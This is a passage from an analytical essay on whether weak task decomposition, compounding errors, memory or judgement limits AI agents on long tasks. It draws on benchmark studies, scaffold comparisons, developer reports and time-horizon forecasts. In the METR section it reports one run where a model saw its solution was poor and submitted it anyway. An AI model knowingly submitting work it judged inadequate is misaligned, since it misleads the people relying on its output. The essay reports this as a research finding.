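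$$\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

of them. With *k* = 3 and *H* = 100, that is 24 rewards. The mathematics shows that seeing further can help, which is different from showing that reasoning can't see ahead at all.

Newer models still struggle to see far ahead. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests models on choices at forks in long tasks and finds that they do worse when the deciding evidence appears only much later. Raising reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting barely helped, changing accuracy by −0.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Both models reasoned most on the hardest forks, so they may have recognised the difficulty without being able to resolve it. The results support the view of Wang's group that early choices are important, but they could equally reflect the poor judgement discussed earlier.

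None of this is direct evidence for hierarchical decomposition, because FLARE never divides a task into subgoals. FLARE also needs a way to simulate what each action would do, which is easy in a graph of known facts and much harder in a company's live database.

### Three games, three kinds of help

In their LUMINA experiments, Rakhsha and colleagues compared help with planning to other kinds of help. A planning oracle describes the next small subtask on an optimal route. A second oracle supplies the current state, such as the agent's position. A third removes the agent's history, and can be used only with the second. This gives six combinations, including no help at all.

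The tests used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which wrote out short reasoning with their longer thinking mode turned off. Larger models did better in every game and so had less room to improve. To make the comparison between sizes fair, larger models got longer tasks, so that every model succeeded about 30% of the time without help in two of the games and about 75% in the third.

| Game | What the agent does | Most useful help | Other results |
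|---|---|---|---|
| ListWorld | Deletes items from a list, working left to right | Removing the history | Supplying the state helped; planning helped little |
| TreeWorld | Searches a branching tree for a value | Supplying the state | |
| GridWorld | Crosses a grid while avoiding holes | Planning | Supplying the state helped little; removing the history hurt |

The differences make sense. In ListWorld, the items to delete are obvious, but each deletion changes the positions of the items after it. To turn the list 7, 3, 9, 4 into 7, 4, the agent first deletes the 3 at position 1 (counting from zero), which moves the 9 into position 1. The plan step "remove the 9" doesn't include this new position. TreeWorld requires the agent to remember which branches it has yet to explore, which is close to keeping track of subgoals. Choosing the route is a large part of the problem only in GridWorld.

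The effects of two of the oracles depended on model size. Planning help was worth about the same at every size, but larger models gained more from knowing the state, and the 14B and 32B models did worse without their history. That drop is odd because the state supplied contained everything needed to choose the best move. Perhaps the larger models were using their earlier reasoning, including plans they had already made, and removing the history removed this along with the irrelevant text.

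These results probably overstate the benefit of planning somewhat, because the oracle has to know exactly where the agent is to name the right next subtask, so its hint can include some state tracking. Even so, planning was the most useful form of help in only one of three games. In some settings, models chose an optimal action on more than 60% of steps and still almost never finished the task.

### Why the experiments disagree

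The experiments are easier to reconcile if we separate the few choices that decide a task from its many routine steps. Suppose a task has *c* crucial choices, each of which the agent gets right with probability *q*, and *t* routine steps, each with accuracy *p*. If errors are independent and every error is fatal, then

$$P(\text{success}) = q^{c}\,p^{t}$$

A database migration might have three crucial choices and 300 routine steps. If the agent makes each choice correctly 80% of the time, the bottleneck depends on its step accuracy:

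| Step accuracy | Success | With perfect choices | With perfect steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 11% | 22% | 51% |
| 99.9% | 38% | 74% | 51% |

At 99.5%, the agent gains most from better execution. At 99.9%, it gains most from better choices, though its ability to choose hasn't changed.

Every experiment except LUMINA mainly tested one side of this formula. The running sum requires no crucial choices, and the Tower of Hanoi requires almost none from a model that knows the method, so both could only reveal weak execution. The factual questions require a few choices and almost no routine work, so they were likely to reveal weak planning. LUMINA tested both sides, and its results varied by game.

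These results show that giving agents the right plan would not eliminate their failures. It could still be true that a few early choices determine the outcome of many tasks and that models make those choices badly. Poor decomposition is one way to make them badly, but the experiments don't isolate its effect. Wang's group improved the choices through lookahead, and the planning oracle in LUMINA gave the agent one subtask at a time, which didn't test whether the agent could divide up the task itself.

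### From puzzles to real work

An agent with ordinary tools would compute the running sum or solve the Tower of Hanoi with a few lines of code. The results on execution therefore apply mainly to work a program can't do, such as interpreting a series of error messages. In the migration, a script can copy 100 batches without miscounting, but the agent still has to decide what to do about the 12 rows the script skipped.

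Those remaining steps are also harder than the ones in the toy tasks. Qwen3-8B made mistakes on fewer than 1% of the additions and copied codes in Serval's basic task. Li and Cai found errors in about 19% of the same model's steps on two tool-use benchmarks. A toy task with easy steps will underestimate how often agents meet a step they can't do. But any mistake in the running sum counts as a failure, while many mistakes in tool use are harmless.

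Self-conditioning may also occur in agent tasks. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from the data behind AgentDebug, looking for agents that kept repeating a mistake or misjudged their progress because of one. They judged that this happened in roughly 20% of failures on general research questions, 33% in online shopping and 48% in household tasks. They admit that these judgements are subjective, and an agent can also repeat a mistake because it has no better idea. The models that produced those failures may also have been more vulnerable to self-conditioning than today's, since thinking removed the effect in the running-sum task.

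Chen and colleagues conclude that reliable execution increasingly depends on the scaffold (the software around the model) more than on the model's own reliability, but that the two are hard to separate. For example, a scaffold that checks row counts after every batch could make execution errors rare without any change to the model. The crucial choices would then be the main weakness.

In the toy tasks, someone can also write a correct plan at the start, which isn't possible in debugging jobs where each fix exposes a new fault. Researchers could still test the migration by comparing three groups of runs. In the first, the agent works alone. In the second, the agent chooses its own subgoals and an engineer keeps the list of what is done, pending and blocked, so any improvement over the first group would come from better bookkeeping. In the third, the engineer also chooses the subgoals, so any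 further improvement would come from better subgoals.

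## Whether decomposing the task for the agent helps

Developers can't choose the subgoals for every run, but they can build some structure into the scaffold. They can limit each model call to one small step, give each subtask to a separate agent, or make the agent work from a checklist. These changes have made some tasks possible and made agents much worse at others. When they help, better subgoals are often not the main reason.

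### A million moves without an error

The most dramatic success is on the Tower of Hanoi. Reasoning models in Apple's tests began to fail at seven or eight disks, but MAKER, the system described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

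MAKER makes a new call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with one move and the resulting position, which the scaffold passes to the next call. The context stays short and never contains a history of the model's mistakes.

The model still makes errors, so MAKER adds a vote. It samples answers to the same step until one answer is ahead of every other by *k* votes. If each sample is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong samples agree on one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

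$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

The reason is that every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead can be paired with one in which every vote is swapped and the rival wins by *k*. The first is (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely as the second, so that ratio is also the odds that the vote ends correctly. With *p* = 0.99, the odds are 99<sup>*k*</sup> to 1.

| Required lead (*k*) | Steps decided wrongly | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 steps |
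|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three to four adds only about a third to the cost, because most votes are unanimous. GPT-4.1-mini had an error rate of around one in a thousand, lower than that of the model in this example, so Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three.

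The formula assumes that errors in samples of the same step are independent. To bring them closer to independence, MAKER discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one of them, the model misread which disk was on top, found three legal moves where the strategy should leave only one, and kept going back over its reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Errors were still not fully independent, as one step took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason.

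Voting also lowers accuracy at any step where the model prefers a wrong answer. If *p* is 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time with a required lead of three and 16% with a required lead of four. A single step like this would ruin most runs. In METR's repeated runs, agents tended to either always succeed or always fail at a given task, so real work may well contain such steps.

### What MAKER was given

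MAKER shows how much a decomposition helps once someone has it, but leaves open whether a model can find one. Meyerson and colleagues state that they assume the steps are already defined and put the strategy in every prompt to test execution alone.

The strategy isn't hierarchical either. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. This rule produces a flat sequence of a million moves with no subgoals. MAKER succeeds by making each step far more reliable, so it supports the view that small errors compound at least as much as it supports the decomposition view.

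Short pieces matter because they make voting affordable. When a call covers *m* steps, its answer is right only if all *m* steps are, so long answers rarely agree with one another. For a given lead, the paper's formula puts the cost of the whole task in proportion to 1/*p*<sup>*m*−1</sup>. With 99% step accuracy, calls of ten steps cost about 9% more than calls of one step, calls of 100 steps cost 2.7 times as much, and calls of 1,000 steps cost about 23,000 times as much. So the pieces have to be small, but they needn't be single steps. (The formula assumes that accuracy doesn't fall within a longer call. Zhao's arithmetic experiment suggests that it does, which would make long calls even more expensive.)

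The Tower of Hanoi is also convenient because the next call needs only the position of the disks and the last move. In the database migration, the call that copies batch 41 might need the new column names, the rule about the payments schema and the reason an earlier batch skipped 12 rows. Someone has to decide what to pass on, and a bad decision would bias every vote in the same way.

In a small trial, Meyerson and colleagues let the model find the steps itself. Agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, voted on the proposals, and split the resulting problems again, up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system solved all of the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. This is encouraging, but many textbooks explain how to break long multiplication into steps, so the model may have learned the decomposition in training.

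### Separate contexts for separate subtasks

*Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Task-Decoupled Planning (TDP), which lets the model choose the subtasks in less artificial work. A supervisor divides the task into subtasks and records the dependencies between them. A planner and an executor then work on each subtask, seeing only its description, the results of the subtasks it depends on, and their own actions so far. If something goes wrong, they revise the plan for that subtask alone. The supervisor can also change the remaining subtasks as results come in.

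In one example, a user wants to visit Illinois but doesn't name any cities. The supervisor creates a subtask to choose the cities, then separate subtasks for flights and accommodation. When the agent finds no return flight on the planned date, it looks for other transport. The accommodation subtask doesn't include the record of the failed flight searches.

Li and colleagues compared TDP with three other methods, including ReAct, the standard agent loop. Plan-and-Act writes an overall plan first and revises it along the way. HotpotQA consists of questions that require several Wikipedia lookups, and ScienceWorld simulates simple experiments.

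| Test and model | ReAct | Plan-and-Act | TDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA accuracy, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72% | 57% | 73% |
| HotpotQA accuracy, GPT-4o | 73% | 48% | 69% |
| ScienceWorld reward, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3 | 45.4 | 56.2 |
| ScienceWorld reward, GPT-4o | 50.6 | 49.7 | 53.2 |

TDP beat Plan-and-Act in every test and used 70% to 82% fewer output tokens. But it did no better overall than ReAct, which has no explicit plan. With 100 problems per test, the differences between TDP and ReAct are too small to mean much.

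TDP had a clearer advantage on TravelPlanner, where the agent plans a trip under many constraints. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it satisfied 32.5% of the users' hard constraints, compared with 15% for ReAct. But hardly any itinerary satisfied every constraint. With DeepSeek-V3.2, TDP and Plan-and-Act each fully solved one of the 120 tasks. With GPT-4o, TDP solved none and Plan-and-Act solved three.

These results don't show whether better plans or cleaner contexts were responsible, because Li and colleagues ran no ablation that separates the two. The comparison with Plan-and-Act is some evidence for cleaner contexts, since both methods write plans but only TDP isolates the subtasks. The large token savings also support this explanation, because they come mostly from not reconsidering the whole plan after every local problem. But TDP's plans also record dependencies, which could make them better.

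It would help a great deal to test an agent that has the same subtasks and dependencies as TDP but sees its whole history at every step. If it matched TDP, then TDP's advantage over Plan-and-Act would come from the plan, and if it did only as well as Plan-and-Act, the advantage would come from isolating each subtask's context. The HiAgent experiment, which organised memory by subgoal, included a similar comparison and showed that both the plan and the isolation mattered, but on only about ten problems.

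### One agent or a team

Giving subtasks to several agents is a stronger form of the same idea. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) provides the best controlled comparison, covering 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every design had the same prompts, tools and computing budget, so the agents in a team had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself.

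In the hierarchical design, a coordinator divides the task among workers and combines their results. In the other three designs, agents work separately, debate as equals, or have a coordinator but also communicate directly with each other. The table shows average success rates across models.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Coordinator and workers | Best of the four team designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
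| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |

Using a team had almost no effect on average across all the benchmarks and team designs (−0.3%), but the results included an 81% relative gain in finance and losses of 39% to 70% in PlanCraft.

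The trajectories help explain the difference. A question about a merger involves regulatory news, company filings and the effect on operations, and three agents can research these at the same time. Making a diorite wall in Minecraft takes three actions. The agent looks up the recipe, puts the diorite in the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A coordinator that has to divide this work assigns one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone can already see, and a third to do the crafting. The team uses its budget on messages about a task that one agent could have finished alone.

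Decomposition therefore hurt performance on PlanCraft. The coordinator had to divide the task, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model would divide it badly if given the choice. But it is evidence against the idea that more structure generally improves planning, since PlanCraft is the benchmark designed to test planning.

Even the gain in finance came mostly from having several agents look for information, rather than from hierarchy. When agents worked separately, with no coordinator and no checking of one another's answers, success still rose by 57%, to about 55%. Adding a coordinator raised it by about eight more percentage points.

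Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in teams on the web-research benchmark. In all three model families, teams with a weak coordinator and strong workers did better than teams with the reverse. If dividing the task well had been the bottleneck, the stronger model should have been more useful as the coordinator. The result comes from only one benchmark, though, and splitting up a web search may not take much skill.

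The study's best-known claim is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of cases on the two benchmarks the researchers used to check it. The statistical support is weaker than this suggests, because the term in their model that directly measures the effect lost significance when they accounted for having only six benchmarks. They cite another term that stayed significant, but it mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are easy for every design.

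Chance could also produce part of the pattern. If a single agent gets lucky on a benchmark, the team looks worse by comparison. The two benchmarks in the check had only 20 tasks per combination, so luck could move a score by 20 percentage points.

### METR's scaffolds against commercial ones

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex build milder structure into the scaffold. They prompt the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and Claude Code can start sub-agents to search code or plan the next steps. If this help relieved a major bottleneck, it should lengthen the model's time horizon.

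METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear improvement from switching scaffolds. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with its own Triframe scaffold, using GPT-5. Triframe chooses among candidate actions, as many of METR's scaffolds do, but also has an adviser suggest a strategy before each step. When METR resampled its results many times to allow for chance, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe may be slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

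In one run, a plan seems to have made things worse. Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan in Claude Code, noticed only at step four that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the model may have a strong drive to tick items off a list and an aversion to unticking them. In other runs, the model used up its limited queries on a script that never printed the results, and a to-do list would not have prevented that.

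The comparison is a limited test of decomposition because the scaffolds differ in many ways besides to-do lists. Claude Code and Codex are designed for people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 often ended a run by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply. METR also thinks that small changes, such as prompting agents not to give up early, could moderately improve the results. It did rule out a shortage of tokens as the reason Claude Code showed no gain, since giving Opus 4.5 four times as many barely changed its time horizon.

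METR found that additional structure made little difference when it compared scaffolds that already performed the basic functions, unlike the one that discarded a model's earlier reasoning on ARC-AGI-3. Its result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues, who write that a better scaffold often lets the same model complete longer tasks.

### What developers report

Developers' own accounts cover much longer projects than the benchmarks do. These accounts are best read as case reports, because they seldom include a proper control group and companies are more likely to publish their successes than their failures.

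According to AI Engineer (2026), Anthropic's early approach used an initializer agent to turn a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a list of features, each with a flag showing whether it passed its tests. The agent also set up a progress file and a code repository. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* explains that each later session made incremental progress and then updated the records, so that the next session could continue the work from an empty context window. The feature list is a decomposition, and the flags and progress file are subgoal bookkeeping.

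In a later post, Anthropic describes a scaffold with three agents. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator builds the software one feature at a time in "sprints", and an evaluator clicks through the running program and reports bugs. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agree on what would count as finished. An engineer gave this scaffold and a single agent, both using Opus 4.5, the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but characters in the games did not respond to the controls. The three-agent scaffold planned 16 features over ten sprints and produced a game the engineer could play, but it cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent.

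When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints. The new model worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program without them. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator started building at once and produced a program with fewer features. The engineer also kept the evaluator, but had it check the work at the end instead of after every sprint. It found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything.

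So the part that divided the work into stages became unnecessary before the parts that decided what to build and checked the result. The planner's value is hard to judge because its prompt told it to be ambitious, and a longer list of features naturally leads to a program with more features. The engineer also had the planner leave out detailed technical plans, out of concern that a mistake in the plan would spread to everything built from it.

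Cursor, which makes a code editor, provides the best case for hierarchy. Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a summary of a Cursor post, reports that building a web browser overwhelmed a single agent. A team of equals did not work either, which ZenML attributes to agents waiting for one another to release locks and avoiding risky changes. Cursor then adopted a hierarchical design. Willison's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) describes planners and sub-planners that create tasks, workers that carry them out, and a judge that decides after each cycle whether the project is finished.

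Cursor reports that hundreds of these workers wrote more than a million lines of code for the browser in about a week. Another project moved Cursor's own code from one web framework to another over three weeks. The result passed the company's automated tests but still needed careful review.

These projects are far larger than anything in Kim and colleagues' study, and the hierarchy apparently made them possible. But a browser has well-documented parts, such as the code that reads a page and the code that draws it, and existing browsers show how to divide the work. Hundreds of agents also need a way to assign tasks, whether or not a single agent could have planned the project. Cursor's case is better evidence that hierarchy helps many agents work in parallel than that it helps one agent plan further ahead.

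Atlassian, by contrast, replaced a hierarchy of agents in its workplace assistant, Rovo, with a single model. In the old system, a coordinator sent each part of a request to a specialist agent for one product, such as Jira or Slack. The coordinator received only summaries of what the specialists found, so it missed connections and could not recover when something failed. The single model has direct access to every tool and works in one loop of up to 150 rounds. On a set of difficult questions, the new system's accuracy was 77%, compared with 71% for the old system with updated models.

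This comparison is more informative than a simple before-and-after one because the baseline used updated models. But the old system had far fewer rounds and half as much time, so the hierarchy may not account for all six points. Atlassian's measure of user satisfaction also rose by only 0.83%.

Atlassian stopped dividing every request by product, whether or not the request divided that way, but it kept some decomposition. When a request has several independent parts, such as investigating a fault through incident reports, bug lists and customer feedback, the model can start a copy of itself for each part. The model also receives written guides with step-by-step workflows for common jobs.

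### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

Several of these reports suggest that stronger models need less imposed structure. Anthropic dropped the sprints with Opus 4.6, and Atlassian says its specialists were a workaround for models that handled long contexts and large tool sets poorly. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that performance improved up to seven agents with the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a team of equals peaked at a smaller size with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

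None of this evidence comes from a clean test. Ideally, researchers would run several generations of models on the same tasks, with and without the same decomposition, and report the difference in performance for each generation.

Shrinking gains would also be hard to interpret. Suppose a checklist prevents half of all failures, whatever the model. A model that fails 60% of the time gains 30 percentage points from it, and one that fails 10% of the time gains five. The second gain is a sixth of the first, but the checklist still prevents half the failures. On harder tasks, where the better model also fails 60% of the time, it would gain 30 points too. Anthropic noticed something like this with its evaluator, which became unnecessary for tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably but still helped with tasks at the edge of the model's ability.

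Rakhsha and colleagues gave larger models longer tasks so that models of every size started with similar success rates. Help with planning then helped about equally at every size. Their largest model had only 32 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to the best current models.

If the gains did shrink on tasks of matched difficulty, one possible reason is that models trained on whole tasks learn to divide them up in their own reasoning. Giving them a list of subtasks would then add nothing. These models would still need decomposition to succeed, but it would no longer be the bottleneck.

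The structure may also have been compensating for a different weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when its context was nearly full, so Anthropic's scaffold cleared the context between sessions and handed the work to a fresh agent. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't finish early, and the engineer removed the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives this as an example of how assumptions about a model's weaknesses become outdated. Someone who saw only that dividing the work into sessions had stopped helping might conclude that the new model was better at decomposition, when the change was in how it behaved near the end of its context.

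If a strong model gains nothing from a supplied list of subgoals in the migration, researchers could tell these explanations apart by deleting the model's own plan partway through. They would remove the list it wrote for itself and any reasoning about what comes next, but keep the rest of the history. If the model quickly writes an equally good list and carries on, it has learned to decompose the task itself. If it carries on just as well without any list, the task probably didn't require much decomposition. If it gets lost, it was relying on a plan it could not easily reconstruct, so saving that plan in a file would still be worthwhile.

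## What each explanation implies for forecasts

Forecasts of what agents will do in two years often start from the growth of time horizons. Whether that growth will continue depends on why agents fail at long tasks. If they lack an ability that nobody has supplied yet, the growth could stop abruptly. If they fail mainly because of small errors, it should continue as long as developers keep reducing those errors.

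### Time horizons since 2019

Kwa and colleagues reported in March 2025 that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. By August 2025, Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

| Date | Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best models at the time | about 50 min | |
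| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | |

The last row comes from METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months, according to The Information's account of the update, which Faisal (2026) cites in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

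The measurements became less precise as horizons approached the length of METR's longest tasks. Thomas Kwa wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update includes much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human times for the new suite are estimates.

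The figures in the table are consistent with the reported doubling time. The increase from 4 hours 49 minutes to 40 hours is about three doublings, and METR published the two results 11 months apart, so each doubling took about 3.6 months. But depending on where the true horizon of Opus 4.5 fell within its interval, there could have been anywhere from one to four and a half doublings in that period.

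A trend fitted to many models is more dependable than a comparison of any two. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons changed more, rising by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look too short, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

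### Cotra's forecast

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra chose a higher figure in case growth had sped up, but abandoned the prediction seven weeks later.

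METR published its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 in February. That was only half of 24 hours, but the model had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and ten months of the year remained. METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to be longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. In March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

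A work week is about 40 hours, which is at the top of the January range and well below 100 hours. Nobody can score either forecast exactly, because the November figure comes from a different set of tasks, and models newer than GPT-6 Astra may have longer horizons. But the first forecast was probably too low, and the second may be too high. A careful forecaster had added two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the current rate, because of one noisy measurement.

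### What each explanation predicts

Suppose agents can't find subgoals in unfamiliar work, and that few tasks under 40 hours require this but 60% of longer tasks do. Agents could then succeed on at most 40% of the longer tasks, however good their other abilities became, so the 50% horizon would stop growing at around 40 hours. Once agents could find these subgoals, the horizon would jump to whatever length their other abilities allowed.

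If only 30% of the longer tasks require hierarchical decomposition, agents that can't do it can still succeed on the other 70%, so the 50% horizon keeps growing while the 80% horizon stalls. A plateau should therefore show up first at high reliability. METR finds very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons, so there was no sign of a plateau on its older tasks. However, METR reads both horizons from the same fitted curve, which could hide a stall that affects only some tasks.

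If compounding errors limit the horizon and fatal errors occur at a constant rate, halving that rate doubles the horizon. A doubling time of 3.6 months then means that developers are halving the rate of fatal errors every 3.6 months. Horizons at higher reliability are a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so they reach the same length after a fixed delay. Under this half-life model, the delay is about 6 months for 80% success and 22 months for 99%. METR's measured 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than its 50% horizons, which suggests a delay of 7 to 9 months for 80% success.

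The data fit fairly well with the 80% horizon being the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's original method, which fits a separate slope for each model, with one that gives every model the same slope. The shared slope makes that fraction constant, and it predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. But this is weak evidence for compounding errors, because we would see the same pattern if models were improving evenly at tasks of all kinds.

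The compounding view also allows for a jump in task length. In the earlier example, an agent that learned to repair most of its errors could complete tasks about ten times as long, an increase equal to 12 months of growth at the current rate.

If memory is the limit, the same model should improve when developers change how it stores and retrieves information, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on ARC-AGI-3. But METR's horizons hardly test whether agents learn on the job, because the people who set the human times were also new to the tasks. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire. If insiders are 5 to 18 times faster, as the maintainers of METR's code were, a newcomer's 40-hour task would take them only 2 to 8 hours. Horizons could therefore keep doubling while agents remained much less useful than experienced staff.

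If judgement is the limit, horizons should grow quickly where a program can check the results and more slowly elsewhere. Recent tests show this pattern. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because it did well at speeding up the training of a small language model. METR was uncertain, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

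This explanation matches the record best, but it leaves open the most important question for forecasting, which is whether judgement is improving as fast as coding from a lower starting point or improving more slowly. Judgement would lag behind coding by a fixed delay in the first case and a growing one in the second. METR's new suite has too few judgement tasks to show which is happening.

### Could a smooth trend hide a missing ability?

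The steady growth of time horizons is evidence that no single missing ability is holding agents back. Training on whole tasks would be a likely way to supply such an ability, and developers greatly expanded that training in 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that this could produce a jump to an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was almost two doublings shorter.

Still, a plateau follows only if decomposition is a single ability that agents either have or lack. It could instead be a collection of skills, such as breaking down a web application, a data migration or a scientific analysis. Models might acquire these one at a time, each slightly raising average performance across many tasks. Decomposition could then be the bottleneck throughout, and its gradual improvement could produce the smooth trend.

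The measurements could also have missed a plateau. The interval for Opus 4.6 covers a factor of 12, or 13 months of growth at the current rate, so it could hide several months without progress. METR's older tasks also took at most about 30 hours and came with clear instructions, and agents may not often need to invent subgoals until the work is longer or vaguer.

### From a work week to a work year

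A person who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 hours. The number of doublings from a 40-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour horizon is

$$\log_2\frac{2000}{40} \approx 5.6$$

If the task horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the doublings needed to reach a year-long task will take about 20 months, so agents would have an even chance of completing one by mid-2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would take about 40 months and reach that point in early 2030. A 10% error in the doubling time moves the mid-2028 date by two months. If the true horizon in November was 2.3 times longer or shorter than 40 hours, that date moves by more than four months.

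The table shows how each explanation could change the result. The assumptions are illustrative, and all but the last use the 3.6-month doubling time.

| Assumption | Months from November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The trend continues, at 50% success | 20 |
| Weak decomposition stops growth for a year, while other abilities improve | 20 |
| Weak decomposition stops growth for a year, and other abilities stop too | 32 |
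| Errors compound, and the user wants 80% success | 26 |
| Errors compound, and the user wants 99% success | 42 |
| Agents learn to repair most errors, for a tenfold gain | 8 |
| The work needs an insider's knowledge, which agents can't retain | 29–35 |
| The work needs judgement, which limits growth to one doubling every seven months | 40 |

A plateau needn't delay the date when agents reach a target horizon. Suppose the horizon reaches 160 hours after seven months and stays there for a year because agents can't divide up longer work. If their other abilities keep improving, those abilities will be good enough for tasks of about 1,600 hours by the time someone solves this problem. The horizon would then jump almost back to the original trend. A forecaster who looked just before the jump would see a year without progress and probably predict a much later date.

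The figure for insider knowledge is probably too high because it applies METR's ratio of 5 to 18 to a whole year, and an outsider who spent a year on the same system would become an insider along the way. An agent that kept good notes might gain some of the same advantage.

### Long projects that divide

Cotra offers a reason to expect faster growth. She argues that many large software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide because each action depends on everything before it. A simple browser game that takes a day to build has parts, but they keep affecting one another. A month-long project often benefits from a design document and a list of separate jobs, and a project that takes years of work nearly always has to be divided among several people.

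If that were entirely true, agents that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents acting as managers and the rest as workers. If "consistently" means 80% of the time, agents would need a 50% horizon of 320 to 480 hours, based on the ratio METR measured between 50% and 80% horizons. At the current rate, they would get there in 11 to 13 months.

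Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project rely on a shared understanding that nobody writes down. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. If the same proportion holds for a year-long project, decomposition would take about 670 hours, and agents would become able to do a task of that length in about 15 months. Decomposition would then be the longest indivisible task in the project. It could become the bottleneck for the largest projects even if it isn't the bottleneck for today's 40-hour tasks.

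Some early evidence supports the optimistic version. Cotra points to agents that wrote a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, work that would take a person weeks or months. But both jobs had unusually precise specifications. METR's definition of a task also excludes work that people can easily split, so these projects may not count as long. One of Cotra's colleagues has therefore proposed measuring a task by how long a large team would need to finish it.

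### Is every doubling equally hard?

The extrapolation treats each doubling as the same amount of progress, which isn't true even within METR's old suite, given its flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason longer tasks must follow the roughly straight line found above 30 minutes, and they sketch a hypothetical curve that flattens and steepens again after one day.

If there were a flat stretch of the same size between 40 and 2,000 hours, almost four of the 5.6 doublings would take almost no time, and the rest would take about six months. If each doubling were instead twice as hard as it is now, all 5.6 would take 41 months. Both are plausible. We would expect a flat stretch if long projects divide into shorter ones, and a steep one if they depend increasingly on judgement.

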